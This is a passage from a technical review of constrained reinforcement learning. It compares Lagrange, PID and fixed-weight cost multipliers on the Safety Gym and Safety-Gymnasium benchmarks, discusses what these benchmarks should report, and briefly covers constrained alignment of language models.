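where x is the prompt, y is the response, and r and c are the reward and cost. Substituting this into the Lagrangian leaves a convex function of λ alone. Minimising it involves no feedback from a changing policy, so the usual oscillation between policy and multiplier can't occur. Li and colleagues, who attribute this approach to Huang and colleagues, object that a neural network may not be able to reproduce the ideal policy. The model could then miss the limit even with the correct multiplier.

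*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) keeps an adaptive multiplier but learns directly from preference pairs, which avoids training the separate reward and cost models that Safe RLHF needs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off during generation, so only the multiplier has to be found. It also describes a successor to Safe RLHF that replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee.

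## What safe reinforcement learning benchmarks show about reward and cost

Few language-model studies report how far the multiplier swings or how often training goes wrong. Simulated robots take less compute to train than language models, so researchers can repeat the same run with many weights, limits and random seeds. They mostly use Safety Gym and its successor, Safety-Gymnasium.

### Robots, tasks and costs

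OpenAI released Safety Gym in November 2019 with three robots. Point moves on a flat surface, with one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can reach goals, press the highlighted one of several buttons, or push a box to a goal. Level 0 has no hazards, level 1 has some and level 2 has many more. In PointGoal1, for example, the Point robot has to reach goals at level 1.

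Besides vases, the robot may have to avoid marked areas on the floor, fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins and the wrong buttons. In the standard setting, each step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to the cost, however many objects the robot touches. The environments have no built-in cost limit. Ray and colleagues chose a limit of 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, which allows unsafe contact in 2.5 per cent of steps.

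Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues, keeps the cost limit of 25 and adds robots, teams of robots and tasks where the robot sees only camera images. In its circle tasks, a robot earns reward for driving around a circle and incurs a cost outside a walled zone. In its velocity tasks, simulated bodies such as the one-legged Hopper earn reward for running and incur a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit.

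A cost limit of 25 requires a much larger change in behaviour in some tasks than in others. Without a constraint, PPO had an average cost of 48 in PointGoal1 and 944 in the velocity task for Ant, a four-legged robot. To meet the limit, it would have to cut its cost by about half in PointGoal1 and by 97 per cent in the Ant task.

### The 2019 comparison

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms in all 18 environments with constraints: PPO and TRPO without a constraint, PPO and TRPO with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, and constrained policy optimization (CPO). The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the amount above the limit at the end of training, and the last column covers all of training.

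| Algorithm | Final return | Final excess cost | Cost per step over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrange multiplier methods kept cost within the limit fairly reliably but lost most of the return. CPO kept much more of the return but exceeded the limit in nearly every environment. This result contradicted the original CPO experiments, and Ray and colleagues attributed the difference to approximation errors in harder environments. However, they left out the learned failure predictor that most of the original experiments had used. They also tuned each algorithm by hand and ran only three seeds per environment.

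The averages hide a failure with Doggo. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk and perform the tasks, but with a multiplier, PPO scored a normalised return of 0.0 and TRPO scored 0.05. Their excess costs were close to zero, so both would look successful on a graph of cost alone.

CPO's disadvantage was smaller when Ji and colleagues tested it again in 2023. CPO and TRPO with a multiplier each finished above the cost limit in 12 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, though CPO's violations were larger on average. PPO with a multiplier exceeded the limit in only six, but its cost oscillated more than CPO's during training and spent more time both far above and far below the limit.

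### Trade-off frontiers in eight tasks

Spoor and colleagues published the most detailed study of how the penalty weight affects return and cost, and revised it in March 2026. They used PPO on four navigation tasks with the Point robot and four velocity tasks. For each task they trained policies with 25 fixed weights from 0.1 to 10. They also compared a well-chosen fixed weight, an ordinary multiplier and a PID multiplier at two cost limits. With ten seeds per setting, this came to

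8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs,

each lasting 35 million steps. Return and cost are averages over the last 5 per cent of training.

The sweep of fixed weights gave an estimated trade-off frontier for each task, and their shapes differed. In PointCircle1, return rises steeply until the cost reaches about 20 and then levels off. In PointButton1, return rises with cost at a roughly constant rate. In the Hopper task, the curve is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and steep again beyond that.

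Because of these shapes, the same limit can be tight in one task and loose in another. When Spoor and colleagues lowered the limit from 25 to 10, the ordinary multiplier's return hardly changed in PointCircle1, but it fell by 71 per cent in PointGoal1, from 22.8 to 6.6, and by 92 per cent in PointButton1. Percentages are safer than slopes for comparing tasks because slopes depend on the units of reward. Spoor and colleagues attribute the steeper frontiers of the velocity tasks to differences in scale, so steepness alone does not show that those limits are more restrictive.

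The weight needed for a given limit also varied between environments. For a limit of 25, the weight estimated from the sweep was 0.73 in PointPush1 and 4.33 in PointButton1. In PointGoal1, the estimate was 2.31 for a limit of 25 and 4.67 for a limit of 10.

Hopper's frontier has a dent, which is puzzling because in theory no fixed weight selects a policy inside a dent. Imperfect training or the smoothing that Spoor and colleagues applied to the curves could have produced it. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient, as Stooke and colleagues did. The reward given up per unit of cost could therefore change during a run, so their weights were not fixed in the usual sense.

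The frontier also depends on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test with five seeds in PointCircle1, soft actor-critic's frontier showed a worse trade-off than PPO's.

### Fixed, ordinary and PID multipliers compared

The table shows average return, then average cost, for each method in the comparison by Spoor and colleagues. The last column shows the method with the highest return among those that met the cost limit.

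| Task | Limit | Fixed weight | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 | Fixed |
| PointCircle1 | 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 | PID |
| PointGoal1 | 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 | Ordinary |
| PointGoal1 | 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 | None |
| PointButton1 | 10 | 0.3 / 11.4 | 0.5 / 7.8 | 3.8 / 15.6 | Ordinary |
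| PointButton1 | 25 | 3.8 / 14.1 | 5.6 / 26.7 | 5.4 / 24.9 | PID |
| PointPush1 | 10 | 0.9 / 11.9 | 0.6 / 8.9 | 2.0 / 10.7 | Ordinary |
| PointPush1 | 25 | 5.0 / 28.1 | 4.4 / 25.4 | 5.5 / 20.4 | PID |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 / 6.3 | 1,683 / 24.5 | 1,444 / 26.6 | Ordinary |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 / 429 | 1,683 / 358 | 1,713 / 347 | PID |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 / 3.0 | 3,128 / 22.6 | 3,132 / 29.8 | Ordinary |
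| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 / 410 | 3,400 / 382 | 4,089 / 418 | Ordinary |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 / 4.8 | 2,746 / 22.3 | 2,965 / 16.8 | PID |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 4,089 / 284 | 2,940 / 315 | 3,366 / 387 | Fixed |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 / 0.5 | 3,387 / 27.8 | 3,332 / 18.6 | PID |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 / 506 | 2,727 / 323 | 2,204 / 377 | Ordinary |

The ordinary multiplier came first seven times, the PID multiplier six times and the fixed weight twice. Some of these wins mean little. For example, the three returns in PointCircle1 at a limit of 10 differ by less than their standard deviations. In PointGoal1 at a limit of 25, no method met the limit, but the fixed weight and the ordinary multiplier missed it by only about 0.5.

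The methods differ more clearly in how often they met the cost limit. The ordinary multiplier met it in 12 of the 16 cases and never exceeded it by more than 11 per cent. The other two methods each met it in nine. The largest violation was in PointGoal1 at a limit of 10, where the PID multiplier finished at a cost of 27.5 and the ordinary one at 9.1. The PID policy had a much higher return there, 22.3, because the limit barely constrained it.

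Spoor and colleagues chose the fixed weights after 250 runs per task, an advantage designers usually lack, but the costs were still often far from the limit. For HalfCheetah at a limit of 400, the mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. An episode's cost in this task cannot be much above 1,000, so a spread that large means that most runs were near one extreme or the other. For example, three runs with costs around 900 and seven around 20 would give almost the same figures. This resembles the predicted behaviour near a tie between two policies, where training reaches one or the other depending on the random seed.

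The frontier can't explain some of the training failures. Any policy allowed at a limit of 25 is also allowed at 400, so relaxing the limit can't lower the best achievable return. But at the looser limit, Ant's average return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 with the ordinary multiplier and from 3,332 to 2,204 with PID. Returns there also varied widely between runs, so some runs probably failed badly.

### A weak test of damping

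The PID multiplier that Spoor and colleagues tested had almost no damping, so their study does not show that PID control fails to damp oscillation. The proportional and integral gains were both 0.0001, and the derivative gain was zero. Stooke and colleagues had damped most oscillations in one task with proportional gains of 0.25 and 1, and Ji and colleagues used 0.1. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common in practice and acknowledge that they tested no other.

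The small gains may also explain the result in PointGoal1. When the cost is 17 above the limit, the proportional term adds only 0.0017 to the multiplier, and the integral term adds another 0.0017 at each update. Each run had 1,750 batches, so with one update per batch, a steady violation of 17 would raise the multiplier from 1 to about 4. The weight estimated from the sweep for this limit was 4.67, so the multiplier might not have reached it by the end of the run. The ordinary multiplier had a step size of 0.035, 350 times the integral gain, and by the published formula it could make the same increase in about five updates.

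Other results at a limit of 10 fit this explanation. The PID multiplier met that limit only in PointCircle1, where the suggested weight was 1.07, almost its starting value. It exceeded the limit in the three tasks with suggested weights of 2.24, 4.67 and 7.95. The explanation is an inference from the published settings, and confirming it would require a run with larger gains.

The scoring was also unsuitable for measuring oscillation. It averages cost over the last 5 per cent of a run, about 87 batches, so a policy whose cost swung rapidly between 0 and 50 would score 25. Violations before that point don't count, so a multiplier that reduced them early in training but finished at the same cost would score no better.

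Earlier evidence for PID came mainly from behavior during training, both in the original Safety Gym experiments and in work by Ji and colleagues, who found that PID runs spent less time far above the limit than runs with an ordinary multiplier. But less oscillation during training did not reliably produce a better final policy. In Ji and colleagues' evaluations of trained policies at level 1, PID exceeded the limit in 11 of 20 navigation tasks, compared with six for the ordinary multiplier. PID reduced the cost from 37.6 to 26.3 in PointGoal1, but in CarGoal1 it finished with a cost of 61.7 and a return of 1.0, compared with a cost of 9.8 and a return of 14.6 for the ordinary multiplier.

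In their ADRC experiments, Zhang and colleagues measured violations throughout training and found that PID usually reduced them, though the size of the benefit depended on the measure. With PPO in CarPush, PID only slightly lowered the share of training spent in violation, but it reduced the average size of the violations from 21 to 12.

Other researchers saw less benefit from PID. *Saute RL* (2022) introduces a method that adds the agent's remaining safety budget to its observations, and compares it with several multipliers. Even after substantial tuning, PID and an ordinary multiplier with TRPO performed about equally well. In a task where a car reaches goals, PID had a slightly lower mean cost (13.7 compared with 16.7), but 1 per cent of its episodes had costs above 83, compared with 64 for the ordinary multiplier. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the ALaM multiplier network, also state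 that PID often does no better than gradient ascent in practice.

These findings are compatible if PID control with gains suited to the task reduces oscillation but does not make a good final policy more likely. None of the experiments shows how to choose suitable gains in advance.

### What a benchmark should report

*Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* observes that many benchmarks compare only the return and cost of the final policy. The conflicting results on PID show that this is not enough to judge stability.

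Methods need to be compared at more than one cost limit, because the best method can change with the limit. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at least one limit where the frontier is steep and one where it is flatter, such as 15 and 40 in PointGoal1 or 20 and 150 in PointCircle1. Most of their comparisons used other limits, so they have not shown how the three methods rank at the recommended ones.

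Results also need to show the spread between seeds, preferably by plotting every run. A mean and standard deviation can hide a split of the runs into two groups, which probably occurred for HalfCheetah. The share of runs that meet the limit, or quantiles like those in *Saute RL*, would reveal such a split. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need, so that more individual runs comply. This margin would help with small variations between runs, but not with runs on which the limit has no effect.

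To measure harm during training, Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate (total cost per step) to a count of violations, because two runs with the same total cost usually carry the same risk, whether or not they exceed the limit. Benchmarks should also report violations, because a steady run and an oscillating one can have the same cost rate.

How the multiplier changes during training helps explain the final cost. If the multiplier is still rising when training stops, the run was too short or the gains were too small. If it repeatedly rises and falls about a quarter-cycle behind the cost, the ordinary feedback loop is oscillating. If it has settled but the cost stays above the limit, that suggests a cap on the multiplier or an error in the cost estimate.

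Spoor and colleagues plot the multiplier, return and cost throughout training, which is more than most studies report. But each curve is an average over ten seeds, and averaging can hide oscillation, as it did in the ReLOAD experiments. Recording each run separately takes little effort, since the software released with Safety-Gymnasium already logs the multiplier and each PID term.

### Hazard costs and general impact

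Unlike a general impact measure, the costs in these benchmarks count only events that the designers listed. Safety Gym's version of PointGoal1, for example, includes a vase that the robot can push around for a whole episode without incurring any cost.

Hazard costs are also easier to learn from. The simulator can detect exactly whether the robot is touching a pillar, using only the current step. Relative reachability and AUP depend on a baseline and on what the agent could achieve later, which can only be estimated in a large environment. Those estimates may change during training, while the cost of hitting a pillar stays fixed at 1.

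How long harm counts also differs. In Safety Gym, a displaced vase stops adding to the cost once the robot leaves it alone, but under an inaction baseline it could count as a deviation for the rest of the episode. A small change in when the robot hits the vase could then change the total penalty considerably, which would make the cost estimate noisier.

The standard hazard costs ignore severity. A runner slightly above the speed limit incurs the same cost as one far above it.

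Ray and colleagues see impact regularizers as part of a wider effort to avoid writing safety rules by hand. They argue that constraints fit this effort because a cost function can be learned from human data. They are more critical of defining safety as reversibility, which would rule out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

The benchmark evidence on multipliers should partly apply to general impact measures, because an ordinary multiplier lags behind the policy whatever the cost represents. The weights, gains and limits that work in the benchmarks probably won't transfer, since they vary widely even among tasks with similar hazard costs. The benchmarks also include no tasks that reward an agent for influence.

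The SafeLife sweeps used a broader penalty, but with fixed weights and a task reward. A closer test would replace the hazard cost in PointGoal1 with AUP or relative reachability and repeat the sweep of 25 weights with ten seeds per weight. Spoor and colleagues report roughly 23 processor core-hours per run, so the 250 runs would take about 5,750 core-hours, plus the computation needed to estimate impact.
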